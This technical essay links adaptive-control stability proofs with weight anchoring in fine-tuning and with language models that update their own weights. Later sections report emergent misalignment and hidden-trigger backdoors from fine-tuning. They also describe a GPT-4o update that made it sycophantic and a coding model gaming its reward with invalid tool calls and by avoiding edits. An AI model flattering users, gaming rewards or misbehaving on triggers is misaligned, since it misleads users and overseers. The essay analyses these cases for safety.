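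The team also flew the drone through gates 110 centimetres wide in lighter winds. Outdoors, with satellite positioning and winds of up to about 17 kilometres per hour, the mean error was 7.5 centimetres.

### What the frozen features cannot represent

In the drag example, (w − v)² is correct only while the wind is faster than the drone. At v = 3 in a wind of 2, the push reverses to −1, but the frozen features with their old coefficients still predict +1. To track this push, the controller would have to reverse the sign of every coefficient whenever the drone overtook the wind. The coefficients would then be changing with the manoeuvre instead of the wind, and the learned features would lose their advantage.

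If every feature is zero, adjusting the coefficients produces no correction, and only the fixed feedback resists a push. In the single-state plant, a constant push of 0.5 would leave a permanent error of 0.5. The conventional controller's integral term would eventually remove this error, but Neural-Fly replaces that term with the learned prediction. A damaged propeller or an unfamiliar load could also cause a lasting error unless some combination of the features fit its effect.

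The problem would not show up in P, because P's equation contains the features but not the measurement y. P therefore shrinks whenever the features are active, even if they fit badly. Schoellig and colleagues list this overconfidence as a weakness of Bayesian linear regression, a closely related method, when its fixed features are wrong. The prediction error φᵀθ̂ − y is a better check. If it stays well above the noise level, the features probably no longer fit.

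The theorem still holds in all these cases because d can be as large as necessary, but its bound on the tracking error may then be too large to be useful. An engineer also can't know d before the flight. A bound on d would have to come from a region where the features are accurate, which raises the same apparent circularity as in the proofs for neural network controllers.

The theorem also assumes that the commanded force acts immediately. On the test drone, computation and communication took at least 15 milliseconds and often 30, and the autopilot then had to tilt the drone before the thrust pointed the right way. The theorem does not cover motors at their limits, a case O'Connell and colleagues leave to future work.

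### Training features for the controller

Neural-Fly trains its features to predict forces accurately, but an adaptive controller can track well without an accurate model. *Adaptive-Control-Oriented Meta-Learning for Nonlinear Systems* (Richards, Azizan and colleagues, 2021) therefore proposed training the features to reduce tracking error instead.

Their method starts with recorded flights, each in its own constant wind, and fits a model to each flight. The adaptive controller then follows many target paths in simulation with each model. The training algorithm computes how the features affect the average squared tracking error plus a small penalty on control effort, and adjusts them to reduce this total. It trains the feedback gains and the adaptation gain at the same time, so the engineer doesn't have to tune them on the real machine.

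The longer version, *Control-oriented meta-learning* (Richards, Azizan and colleagues, 2022), compares these features with ones trained by regression. The comparison used a simulated rotorcraft that moves in a vertical plane, with winds of up to 6 metres per second in training and up to 9 in testing. Across 200 test paths and ten repetitions of the training, the control-oriented features gave the lowest tracking error whichever gains the controller used. The regression features came close only with many training flights and certain gains. The better tracking sometimes required slightly more control effort.

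This doesn't show that the method would beat Neural-Fly. The regression baseline generalizes an earlier method by O'Connell's group, and the comparison used an adaptive law driven only by the tracking error. Neural-Fly's law also uses the prediction error, so accurate force predictions can help it more. All the tests were in simulation, and O'Connell and colleagues note that the 2021 paper has no stability or robustness analysis. A fair comparison would test both sets of features on the same drone.

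Richards and colleagues also show what learned features add to a conventional controller. If the features are constant, the vehicle starts on its target path and the controller's coefficients start at zero, their adaptive controller for the rotorcraft is identical to a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller with fixed gains. A similar equivalence is central to the dispute over L1 control. Features that vary with the state break the equivalence, because the correction then depends on how the vehicle is moving as well as on its past errors.

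### Refreshing the features slowly

Features that stop fitting could be replaced during operation. *Deep Model Reference Adaptive Control* (Joshi and Chowdhary, 2019) presents a design that adapts the last layer continuously and retrains the hidden layers on a slower timescale. The paper offers this design as an alternative to deep reinforcement learning for applications that need stability guarantees.

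Between refreshes, the features are fixed and the usual argument applies, but a refresh changes the meaning of every coefficient. Suppose the controller in the original example, with θ = 2 and Γ = 10, has learned the correct coefficient for the feature x, and retraining replaces x with 2x. The new feature can represent the push equally well, but the correct coefficient is now 1, so the controller, still using 2, cancels twice the actual push. The parameter error of 1 adds 0.05 to V, which allows a tracking error of up to about 0.32.

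One such jump, like one sudden change in the plant, does little harm. Frequent jumps could push V up faster than it falls, so the proof needs a limit on how often the features are refreshed or how much each refresh adds to V. The controller can reduce the jump by refitting the coefficients when it installs the new features. In this example, halving θ̂ would leave the control input unchanged.

A controller can instead adapt all the layers continuously, as in the methods Patil analysed in 2026. Freezing the hidden layers simplifies the stability proof, as one of his conditions shows. For a law that identifies a plant from a moving window of data, the leakage must exceed a threshold proportional to the length of the window, the limit on the weights, and the curvature of the network's output with respect to its weights. If only the last layer adapts, the output is linear in the adjustable weights,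 so its curvature is zero and any positive leakage satisfies the condition. But the bounds in Patil's analysis grow with the network's approximation error, and freezing the hidden layers removes the main means of reducing that error in flight.

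## Anchoring fine-tuned weights to their pretrained values

Freezing the hidden layers, as Neural-Fly does, is the strictest way to preserve what a network has learned. A less strict way is to let every weight change while pulling it back towards its old value. Researchers have studied this mostly for large networks such as language models. Developers first train these on a huge, general dataset (pretraining) and then on a smaller, specialized one (fine-tuning). Fine-tuning can damage abilities that the new data don't exercise, which is known as catastrophic forgetting.

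### L2-SP: a pull towards the starting point

Fine-tuning adjusts the weights w to reduce a loss J(w), which measures the network's error on the new data. Developers often add weight decay, an L2 penalty that pulls every weight towards zero. Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018), in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*, argued that zero is a poor reference point for a network that already works. They used the pretrained weights w₀ instead and minimized

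J(w) + (α/2)‖w − w₀‖².

The penalty that anchors weights to their pretrained values is called L2-SP, where SP stands for "starting point". If the new task needs a new final layer, that layer has no pretrained values, so it keeps ordinary weight decay.

Li and colleagues experimented with image classifiers pretrained on photographs of either objects or scenes. After fine-tuning each network on a new task, they put the original final layer back and measured how much accuracy the network had lost on the old task.

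| New task | New accuracy, weight decay | New accuracy, L2-SP | Points lost on old task, weight decay | Points lost on old task, L2-SP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor scenes | 79.6% | 84.2% | 24.1 | 5.3 |
| Dog breeds | 81.4% | 85.1% | 14.1 | 4.7 |
| Objects, 30 images per class | 81.5% | 83.5% | 15.4 | 4.2 |
| Objects, 60 images per class | 85.3% | 86.4% | 16.9 | 3.6 |

L2-SP did better than weight decay on both the old and the new tasks. The comparison probably overstates its advantage on the old tasks, because weight decay pulls the network away from its pretrained weights. Freezing some of the early layers improved fine-tuning with weight decay, but it still did not beat L2-SP with every layer trainable, however many layers Li and colleagues froze.

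### The penalty as leakage

In continuous time, gradient descent on the penalized loss is

dw/dt = −Γ∇J(w) − Γα(w − w₀).

The last term is the leak towards a prior estimate from sigma-modification, with w₀ as the prior and α as the leak strength σ. In ordinary training, which moves in steps with a learning rate η, each step closes a fraction ηα of the gap between w and w₀. (This holds for plain gradient descent. The Adam optimizer divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's size, so the pull remains a simple leak only if the program applies it separately.)

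A quadratic loss shows where the weights come to rest. Take a single weight that starts at 0, with J = h(w − 2)²/2, so that the new data favour the value 2 and h is the curvature of the loss. With α = 0.1, the two forces balance when h(w − 2) + 0.1w = 0, which gives

w = 2h/(h + 0.1).

A weight with curvature 1 settles at 1.82, close to the new target, while one with curvature 0.01 settles at 0.18, close to its starting value. The penalty therefore has little effect on weights that the new data strongly determine, and mostly keeps the others from moving. Li and colleagues derive the same compromise for many weights, along each eigenvector of the matrix of second derivatives.

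Stopping training early has a similar effect. Without a penalty and with Γ = 1, the weight with curvature 0.01 reaches 0.18 after about 9.5 units of time, by which point the other weight is practically at 2.

### Elastic weight consolidation

The curvature h describes the new task, but forgetting depends on how sensitive the old task is to each weight. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, therefore gave each weight its own penalty:

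(λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(wᵢ − w₀ᵢ)².

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) uses a penalty that acts like a spring holding each weight near its old value, with stiffer springs for the weights that matter more to the old task. The stiffness Fᵢ is the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the network's output probabilities depend on weight i. Near a minimum, it equals the curvature of the old task's loss, and computing it requires only first derivatives.

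The formula comes from Bayes' rule. After the first task, a probability distribution over the weights contains all the information that the task's data provide about them, and this distribution becomes the prior for the second task. EWC approximates it by a Gaussian centred on the learned weights. The negative logarithm of that Gaussian is, up to a constant, a quadratic penalty on moving away from those weights.

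For example, suppose two weights start at 0 and the new task's loss is lowest when both are at 2, with curvature 1 for each. The old task's loss has curvature 10 for the first weight and 0.01 for the second. An equal pull of 0.1 on both weights lets them move to 1.82, which raises the old task's loss by about 16.5. EWC with λ = 1 holds the first weight at 0.18 and lets the second reach 1.98, which raises the old task's loss by about 0.2. An equal pull of 10 would protect the old task just as well, but it would also hold the second weight at 0.18, so the network would learn little of the new task.

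Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested elastic weight consolidation (EWC) on handwritten digits, with the pixels shuffled in a different fixed way for each task. With plain training, the network forgot the first task while learning the second. Penalizing changes to all weights equally reduced the forgetting, but the network then couldn't learn the second task well. With EWC, it learned the second task and retained the first. They also trained agents on ten Atari games in turn. Human-level play earned one point, the maximum for each game. Without EWC, the total score stayed below one, while agents with EWC learned several games. The EWC agents also had a separate short-term memory for each game and a few game-specific parameters.

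Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), in a replication also called *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, confirmed that EWC greatly reduces forgetting on shuffled and rotated digits but learns new tasks slightly less efficiently. In Li and colleagues' experiments, adding the Fisher weights to L2-SP preserved another 0.4 to 0.6 points on the old task and made no significant difference on the new one.

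### A hard limit as projection

Instead of a penalty, a developer can forbid the weights from moving further than a distance R from w₀. Whenever a training step ends outside this limit, the program moves the weights straight back to it:

w ← w₀ + R(w − w₀)/‖w − w₀‖.

When the steps are small, this removes only the outward part of the update, so it is parameter projection without a tolerance, onto a ball centred on the pretrained weights.

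On the quadratic loss with curvatures 1 and 0.01, the penalty of 0.1 leaves the two weights at (1.82, 0.18), a distance of 1.83 from the start. A hard limit of 1.83 on that distance, without a penalty, leads to the same point, because the weights reach the limit and then move along it.

The two methods differ when fitting the new data requires a larger change in the weights. If the target is 20 instead of 2, the penalty lets the weights move 18.3 from their pretrained values, ten times as far as before, while the hard limit still keeps them at 1.83.

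### What the penalty bounds

The penalty does allow a small Lyapunov proof. Let V be the whole penalized loss, J(w) + (α/2)‖w − w₀‖². Under gradient descent in continuous time, V falls at a rate of Γ times the squared length of its gradient, so it never exceeds its initial value, J(w₀). If J cannot be negative, it follows that

‖w − w₀‖ ≤ √(2J(w₀)/α).

In the quadratic example this limit is about 6.4, and the actual distance is 1.83. (Real training estimates the gradient from random batches of data, so V can rise from one step to the next.)

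Fine-tuning differs from adaptive control in what V contains. Ioannou and Kokotovic introduced leakage to complete a boundedness proof for a closed loop. Their V included the tracking error, so a bound on V also bounded the plant's behaviour. In fine-tuning, V contains only the loss on the new data and the distance from the old weights. There is usually no equation for how a language model's answers affect its users, or for how their replies affect its next answers. The proof therefore bounds how far the weights have moved, but not how the model behaves on prompts outside the training data.

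Projection has the same limitation, as in the example with a wrong bound, but in that example the engineer could calculate which values of θ̂ would stabilize the plant. Nobody can do the equivalent calculation for a language model's weights, and small updates sometimes change the model's behaviour broadly.

### Does weight distance predict forgetting?

A bound on weight distance would still be useful if distance reliably predicted forgetting. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) tested whether it does. The paper investigated why reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own successful answers, causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on fixed example answers.

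Researchers pretrained a small network on images of digits and clothing, fine-tuned it on the digits alone, and measured how much it forgot about the clothing. For each candidate measure of change, they fitted a quadratic curve and calculated R², the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve explained.

| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| Weight distance, sum of absolute changes | 0.34 |
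| Weight distance, squared and weighted by Fisher information | 0.58 |
| Weight distance, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Change in the network's internal activations | 0.52 to 0.55 |
| KL divergence from the original outputs, on the new task | 0.96 |

The KL divergence measures how far the fine-tuned network's output probabilities have moved from the original ones. Some networks moved far in weight space without forgetting, and others forgot after moving only a little. Even the Fisher-weighted distance, which EWC penalizes, was a weak predictor of forgetting. On language models, the KL curve fitted less closely, with an R² of 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues say they can't explain why the KL divergence predicts forgetting so well and don't know whether the result extends to the largest models.

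Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, offer a reason why weight distance can mislead. They treat a model's factual memory as a matrix that turns a subject's internal representation, its key k, into an answer. Learning a new fact adds

ΔW = η(u − ū)kᵀ,

where u is the output direction of the new answer and ū is the average direction of the model's current predictions. The effect on another subject with key k′ is proportional to kᵀk′, the overlap between the two keys. But the size of ΔW does not depend on k′ at all. Two updates can therefore move the weights equally far, and one may corrupt a stored fact that the other leaves alone.

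One experiment tested how overlap between new and known names affects forgetting in a language model. The model was taught the countries of invented places, some with names that resembled real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others with random codes for names. After a million new facts, accuracy on real places had fallen by 39 points with the realistic names and by at most 4 with the codes. With 10,000 realistic names, accuracy fell by about 10 points, and an L2 penalty pulling the weights towards an earlier snapshot of the model hardly reduced this drop. A stronger penalty reduced it only by impairing the learning of new facts.

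Other results do link distance from the original weights to forgetting. The fine-tuning method in *RAFT* (2026) left a model's weights 12.6 per cent closer to the original than standard fine-tuning did, with less forgetting. In *ORBIT* (2026), checkpoints that had moved further from the original model were worse at ordinary text tasks, and the method uses this distance to decide when to average the weights with earlier ones. *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025) hypothesizes that supervised fine-tuning overwrites more than reinforcement learning because its updates are much larger.

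These findings are compatible with *RL's Razor*. Distance and forgetting both tend to grow during a training run, so distance can be a useful warning sign within a run even if it is a poor way to compare training methods.

The KL divergence does not always predict forgetting either. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation between the two on one dataset and often a negative one on another, although each correlation used only six data points. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), the model trained by reinforcement learning retained its earlier skill better despite its larger KL divergence.

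### Anchoring language models

The comparison between anchoring and leakage works best for slow drift. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, pretrained small models on an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned them on sequences that used only half of its rules. The models soon stopped generating sequences that used the omitted rules, but could still interpret those rules in context for orders of magnitude more training steps. That ability eventually faded too, because random noise in the updates kept moving the weights.

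Pulling a weight toward its pretrained value limits this drift. Each Adam update has a size of roughly η, regardless of the gradient's size. If the updates' signs are random, the weight's typical distance from its start after t steps is η√t, which grows without limit. With a pull of strength λ, the distance levels off at about √(η/(2λ)). For η = 0.0001 and λ = 0.1, this is about 0.022, which the weight would reach after about 50,000 steps without the pull.

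Luo and colleagues found that a pull towards the pretrained weights slowed or prevented the loss of internal representations, while weight decay could speed it up. Neither changed the early shift in the models' outputs. A persistent gradient caused that shift, and the pull was too weak to oppose it. A model can therefore behave differently even if its weights stay near their original values and its internal representations remain largely intact.

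Anchoring the weights of real language models usually helps a little. Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 8,000 facts it could already reproduce and 8,000 it could not, then tested it on other facts it could reproduce before fine-tuning.

| Method | Accuracy on old facts | Accuracy on new facts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 78.0% | 94.6% |
| L2 pull towards an early snapshot | 80.9% | 94.9% |
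| EWC | 82.6% | 94.8% |
| Self-distillation | 90.8% | 93.4% |

Self-distillation penalizes the KL divergence from a frozen copy of the model instead of the distance between weights. A stronger EWC penalty raised accuracy on old facts to 86.9 per cent, but accuracy on new facts fell to 44.4 per cent. EWC was at a disadvantage here because Kaplan and colleagues had no access to the pretraining data and had to estimate each weight's importance from a sample of known facts. *Attention Sensitivity Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a similar trade-off: pulling all the weights toward their pretrained values kept a model near its original accuracy but left no meaningful fine-tuning signal.

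EWC did much better in Scholz, Thulke and colleagues (2026), *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation*. They fine-tuned a billion-parameter model to translate from Amharic and measured its average score on general tests such as mathematics and coding. The score fell from 44.9 to 38.6 with standard fine-tuning, 39.7 with a KL penalty and 42.4 with EWC.

This reverses the order that Kaplan and colleagues found, probably because of the data each method used. The KL penalty compared outputs only on translation prompts, while EWC estimated the importance of each weight from 75,000 general examples. In the experiment on facts, the old facts were of the same kind as the training questions, so penalizing changes in the outputs for those questions also protected the old facts.

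Developers can also mix old data into fine-tuning, much as concurrent learning reuses past measurements. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) found that replaying pretraining data greatly reduces forgetting. In *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), combining a KL penalty with replay of data similar to the pretraining data almost eliminated forgetting in models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, though it slightly hindered new learning.

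Scholz and colleagues also tested whether EWC protects a model's ability to follow instructions about the translation itself. They fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters on a million pairs of Spanish and English sentences. Its general score fell from 66.8 to 55.8 with standard fine-tuning and to 63.3 with EWC, though their abstract gives a smaller loss for EWC, 1.7 points. Yet the EWC model followed requests for a formal tone or a particular grammatical gender about as poorly as the model fine-tuned without it. In one example, both models were asked for a formal translation but used the informal Spanish word for "with you". Only mixing examples of these instructions into the training data preserved the ability, and the benefit did not carry over to new wordings of the same request.

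## A language model that updates its own weights: which assumptions fail

Developers usually finish fine-tuning a language model before they release it. If the weights keep changing while people use the model, it becomes more like an adaptive controller. Each update changes the answers, users react to those answers, and their reactions may shape the next update. A stability proof for this loop would need a replacement for each assumption of the classical proof.

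### SEAL: a model that writes its own training data

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a method for training a model to produce the data for its own updates. The model reads a passage and lists its implications. A program fine-tunes the model on this list, called a self-edit, and then tests whether the model can answer questions about the passage without seeing it.

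The updates use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps each large weight matrix W fixed and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product BA is added to W. For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix, the smallest adapter (rank 1) has 2,000 adjustable numbers instead of a million.

A slower loop teaches the model to write better self-edits. For each of 50 passages, the model writes five self-edits, and the program tries each one on the current weights. The program keeps the self-edit that leads to the best answers and trains the model to write more like it. Zweiger and colleagues ran this loop twice on a model with seven billion weights. The table shows the model's accuracy on questions about new passages, after learning either one passage or 200 together.

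| Training data | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage itself | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and implications, before the slower loop | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and implications written by GPT-4.1, a larger model | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Such gains are also possible without the slower loop. Asking the untrained model to rewrite the passage in several ways gave 49.4 per cent, and training it to produce better rewrites raised this to 55.6 per cent.

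In a second test, a smaller model chose its own training settings for eight visual puzzles, which the team had selected because suitable settings could solve them. The share of its choices that led to a correct answer rose from 20 per cent before the slower loop to 72.5 per cent after it. The model solved none of the puzzles without a weight update.

Most of these tests started each update from the same weights. To measure forgetting, Zweiger and colleagues updated one model on a stream of eight passages and retested it on the earlier ones after each update. Accuracy on the earlier passages declined gradually but did not collapse. SEAL includes nothing designed to prevent forgetting.

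### Systems that change in use

SEAL is a laboratory method, but the software company Cursor updates a commercial model from its users' reactions. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the process in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor collects billions of tokens (words or fragments of words) from conversations with its programming model, Composer. It turns users' reactions into rewards, adjusts all the weights, and releases the new version if tests show no significant regression. Each cycle takes about five hours. In one comparison, users kept 2.28 per cent more of the model's edits and sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied replies. Cursor trains its autocomplete model, which handles over 400 million requests a day, in a similar way.

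*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that, unlike Composer, decided how to change its own weights. The model had 27 billion weights and was not allowed to use gradient descent. It received its graded answers to practice maths problems and a workspace where it could edit its weights with code, and it could run itself up to 20 times to test its edits. Its best edit raised accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2 to 63.8 per cent, partly because fewer answers reached the length limit.

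A version with nine billion weights submitted an edit that its own tests did not support, and its accuracy fell from 47.5 per cent to zero. The larger model withdrew its edits in five of the eight sessions behind the best result. Fan and colleagues write that it "keeps getting better", but The Rio Times notes in *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) that each session started from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate. The newspaper found no independent replication.

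### The classical assumptions applied to these systems

| Assumption | Status for a large language model | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| Linear parameterization | False for the whole network, nearly true for small enough updates | Adapt only the last layer, or bound the residual |
| A known set containing good parameters | Unknown | A set whose members all behave acceptably |
| A measured error of known sign | Available for checkable tasks, sometimes false for user feedback | Independent grading |
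| A model of how outputs affect later inputs | Unknown | Limits on how strongly users and software react |
| A region with bounded approximation error | Unknown for any useful range of prompts | A restricted task with a fallback outside it |
| Excitation | Usually false when the new data are narrow | Varied examples and old data |

### Linear parameterization

In the classical proof, the parameter error multiplies a known signal, so the adaptive law can cancel the resulting term. A language model's weights act through many layers, and their effects multiply one another. LoRA reduces the number of adjustable weights but does not make the output linear in them. If training changes A by Ã and B by B̃, starting from B = 0, the adapter becomes

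B̃A + B̃Ã.

The last term is a residual like the one in the two-layer network. Freezing A would remove it, but the layers above the adapter would still respond nonlinearly.

The difficulty is finding a bound on the total residual that is small enough to be useful. Patil's analysis provides bounds of this kind, but the largest network in its tests had 356 parameters, and SEAL's larger model has about 20 million times as many.

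### A known set of good weights

Projection uses a set that contains the true parameter. A language model has no single true setting of its weights, but its original weights are known to be acceptable, so any ball around them contains at least one acceptable setting. As the wrong-bound example showed, this does not guarantee good behaviour throughout the ball.

The good weights need not form a convex set either. If a two-layer network outputs wvx and should output x, then the weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are both correct, but their midpoint, (0, 0), always gives zero.

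Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, showed that narrow training can cause broad misbehaviour. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which it answered programming requests with insecure code and did not warn the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time, while the original model gave none. Some of these answers said that AI should enslave humans.

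Training on the same insecure code did not produce the broad misbehaviour when the requests said that the code was for a computer security class. The wording of the requests therefore affected what the model learned from identical answers.

Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, produced the effect with a single rank-1 adapter in a model with 14 billion weights. Such an adapter changes a layer's output from Wx to

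Wx + b(aᵀx),

where a and b are columns of trainable numbers. Every input for which aᵀx is not zero receives a push along b. If later layers treat that direction as a general tendency towards harmful answers, a few thousand numbers can affect replies on many subjects. In a companion paper, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) found a direction in one misbehaving model and used it to suppress misbehaviour in others that had learned from different data.

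These experiments show that a limit on the size or rank of an update cannot by itself exclude bad weights. They used deliberately harmful training data, so they do not show that SEAL's updates cause the same problem. A small edit can also be very useful. The Rio Times describes an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra, a much larger OpenAI model, edited 0.016 per cent of a small model's weights and raised the small model's score on a maths test from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent.

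### A measured error of known sign

SEAL has a clear error signal because each passage comes with questions and reference answers. Zweiger and colleagues note that it therefore can't learn from passages without questions, and suggest letting the model write its own. But a model that misinterpreted a passage could then write incorrect reference answers and be rewarded for repeating the mistake.

User reactions are harder to interpret. A request for a shorter answer might apply to one reply or to every later conversation. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) notes that a user's next message may imply several changes, each for different circumstances, or give no reliable basis for a lasting change.

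In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made it excessively agreeable. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the model validated users' doubts, encouraged their anger and urged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept such behaviour in check.

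A one-weight model shows how this could happen. Let w measure how readily the model agrees with users, with an ideal value of 1. The main reward pulls w towards 1 with strength p, while approval ratings always push it up at a rate of 0.1:

dw/dt = p(1 − w) + 0.1.

The weight settles at 1 + 0.1/p. If p falls from 1 to 0.2, that value rises from 1.1 to 1.5. The approval signal hasn't changed, but the main reward opposes it less strongly.

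A Nussbaum gain, which switches between both directions, would not solve this problem, because the error must be measured correctly to show which direction is wrong. If the measurement is users' approval, an update that makes the model more flattering can be mistaken for an improvement.

Training also exposed faults in Composer's reward. Cursor originally discarded examples in which the model made an invalid request to a software tool. Composer learned to make such requests on tasks where it was likely to fail, because this avoided a negative reward. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid requests as failures.

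In another case, Composer asked more clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it did not write. Cursor noticed the model was editing less and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make such cheating easier to catch because they want their work done. This argument is stronger for missing edits than for flattery, which users may reward.

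### How outputs affect later inputs

The classical proof requires an equation for the plant, which here includes the people and software that respond to the model's answers. Jackson and colleagues call the user the hardest part of Composer's environment to simulate, which is why they train on real conversations. Doing so removes the errors of a simulated user, but it does not provide an equation that predicts how users will react to the next version.

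Delays matter here as they did in the shower example. Suppose each new version tries to correct a fraction k of the error in w, now measured as its distance from the ideal value. If the feedback comes from the current version, the next error is

(1 − k) × current error,

and repeated updates converge for k between 0 and 2. If the feedback comes from the previous version, the next error is instead

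current error − k × previous error.

Now k must be below 1, or below about 0.62 if the feedback comes from two versions back. These limits assume that a given change always has the same effect on the measured error, but in a real service the effect could vary with the users and their tasks.

Cursor tries to train each version of Composer on data from that same version. Jackson and colleagues warn that training on older data makes it more likely that updates will keep reinforcing a behaviour after it has stopped helping. They also expect feedback to become less frequent as Composer takes on longer tasks, although users will then be judging complete results.

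SEAL's updates affect its later training data because the same model writes the self-edits, even though its question tests have no human feedback loop. A self-edit that helped an earlier version may not help the current one. Zweiger and colleagues therefore recalculate the rewards with the current weights, which keeps the rewards relevant but does not prove that the sequence of updates is stable.

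In their survey, Schoellig and colleagues match each learning method with the knowledge it requires and the guarantees it can provide. Reinforcement learning without a model of the plant requires little prior knowledge, but they list its intrinsic guarantee as "none". Stronger guarantees require more prior knowledge, such as the model's structure or limits on its errors.

### A region with bounded error

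The proofs for neural network controllers restrict the state to a region where the approximation error is small. Limiting the length of a prompt makes the set of inputs finite, but a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens still allows about 6 × 10⁵¹ prompts of ten tokens. Developers cannot test them all, so a bound would need some rule connecting the model's behaviour on tested and untested prompts.

Similarly worded prompts do not always get similar answers. Betley and colleagues also trained a model that misbehaved only when a prompt contained a particular trigger and otherwise looked normal, so adding a short piece of text to a prompt could change the answer greatly.

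Even questions about a single fact can be misleading. *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues, 2026) uses invented facts, one of which is that the metal Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. A model that has learned to repeat this statement may still fail to work out that a Zorvathine container could not hold liquid nitrogen. After training on repeated statements, the share of answers that included the relevant fact was 26 to 28 percentage points higher than the share that answered the question correctly. Training on varied examples reduced the gap to 3 or 4 points.

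A developer could define a narrower region, such as a fixed set of forms the model must fill in, and use a frozen model for everything else. Sanner and Slotine's controller similarly switched to a fixed design outside its network's region. The language system would need a reliable way to detect prompts outside the region, and the frozen model would need to be safe on those prompts.

### Excitation and forgetting

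The training data have to exercise the behaviour that developers want to preserve, or the model may forget it. The data don't have to identify every weight, since different weights can give the same behaviour.

O'Neill and colleagues taught a model 20 facts one after another, merging each LoRA update into the weights before the next. When trained on repeated statements of each fact, the model ended up answering only 1 per cent of questions about the first 19 facts correctly. Training on 24 varied examples per fact raised this to 46 per cent.

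A further experiment separated the training of an old fact from that of ten later ones.

| Training of the old fact | Ten later facts as repeated statements | Ten later facts as varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statements | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

How the later facts were taught mattered much more than how the old fact was taught, so learning a fact well at the start didn't protect it from poor training data later.

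The team also penalized overlap between successive adapters so that each update would act on different input directions. This cut the average overlap from 0.0076 to 0.0029, but accuracy rose only from 44.4 to 46.7 per cent, too small a change to establish a benefit. The overlap was already very small without the penalty, so interference between these input directions probably was not the main cause of forgetting.

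Some of the apparently forgotten information remained in the weights. In 54 cases, a model trained on repeated statements failed every question about an old fact. In the median case, the fact's log-probability still retained 69 per cent of its increase from the original training. This is another reason to check a model's internal state separately from its answers.

Replaying old data can reduce this forgetting. Another approach, from Google Research, gives a model an offline "sleep" phase. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It*, the method moves recent information into newly activated weights and then trains the model on examples it generates. When a model was taught new languages in sequence, it forgot earlier ones under ordinary fine-tuning but lost almost nothing with the sleep method. Excitation is therefore the easiest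 of the missing assumptions to repair, although replay protects only the behaviour that its examples exercise.

### Near-linear training

The strongest theoretical counterargument starts from results on very wide networks. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) proved in *Neural Tangent Kernel* that training an infinitely wide network with suitable random starting weights is equivalent to training a model with fixed features. Each weight moves so little that the features hardly change, but the combined movement of all the weights can still change the output substantially.

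A wide version of the earlier two-layer network shows why. Let its output be

(1/√m) Σ wᵢvᵢx,

with m hidden units, x = 1 and every starting weight equal to 1 or −1. Moving every weight by 1/(2√m) in the helpful direction changes the linear part of the output by 1. The nonlinear residual is at most 1/(4√m). This limit is 0.25 for one unit but only 0.0025 for 10,000 units.

Real language models have finite width and do not start fine-tuning from random weights. Even so, *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2023) found that a fixed-feature approximation often described fine-tuning well across 14 language tasks when each task was phrased as filling in a missing word. This supports the reply for short fine-tuning runs on limited tasks.

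If the approximation holds, developers can also estimate side effects. For a network with one output, a small training step on prompt x changes the output on another prompt x′ by approximately

−η × (error on x) × φ(x)ᵀφ(x′),

where η is the learning rate and φ contains the output's derivatives with respect to the weights. A large overlap between the two lists of derivatives means a large side effect. A developer could check this for important prompts before accepting an update.

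A proof would still need a bound on the residual for the actual model over the whole sequence of updates. Hundreds of small steps can add up to a large change, and recalculating the features along the way creates the same problem as refreshing them in a neural controller. Forcing a network to stay nearly linear may also reduce performance, as Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2019) found for image networks in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*. Linearity would not correct a misleading reward or provide a model of how users respond.

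### Updating a last layer or a small adapter

Updating only the last layer, as Neural-Fly does with its frozen features, restores linearity more directly. For a fixed prompt, a language model's next-token scores are linear in the last layer's weights. This is true at any distance from the original weights, so developers would not need to keep the updates small to preserve linearity.

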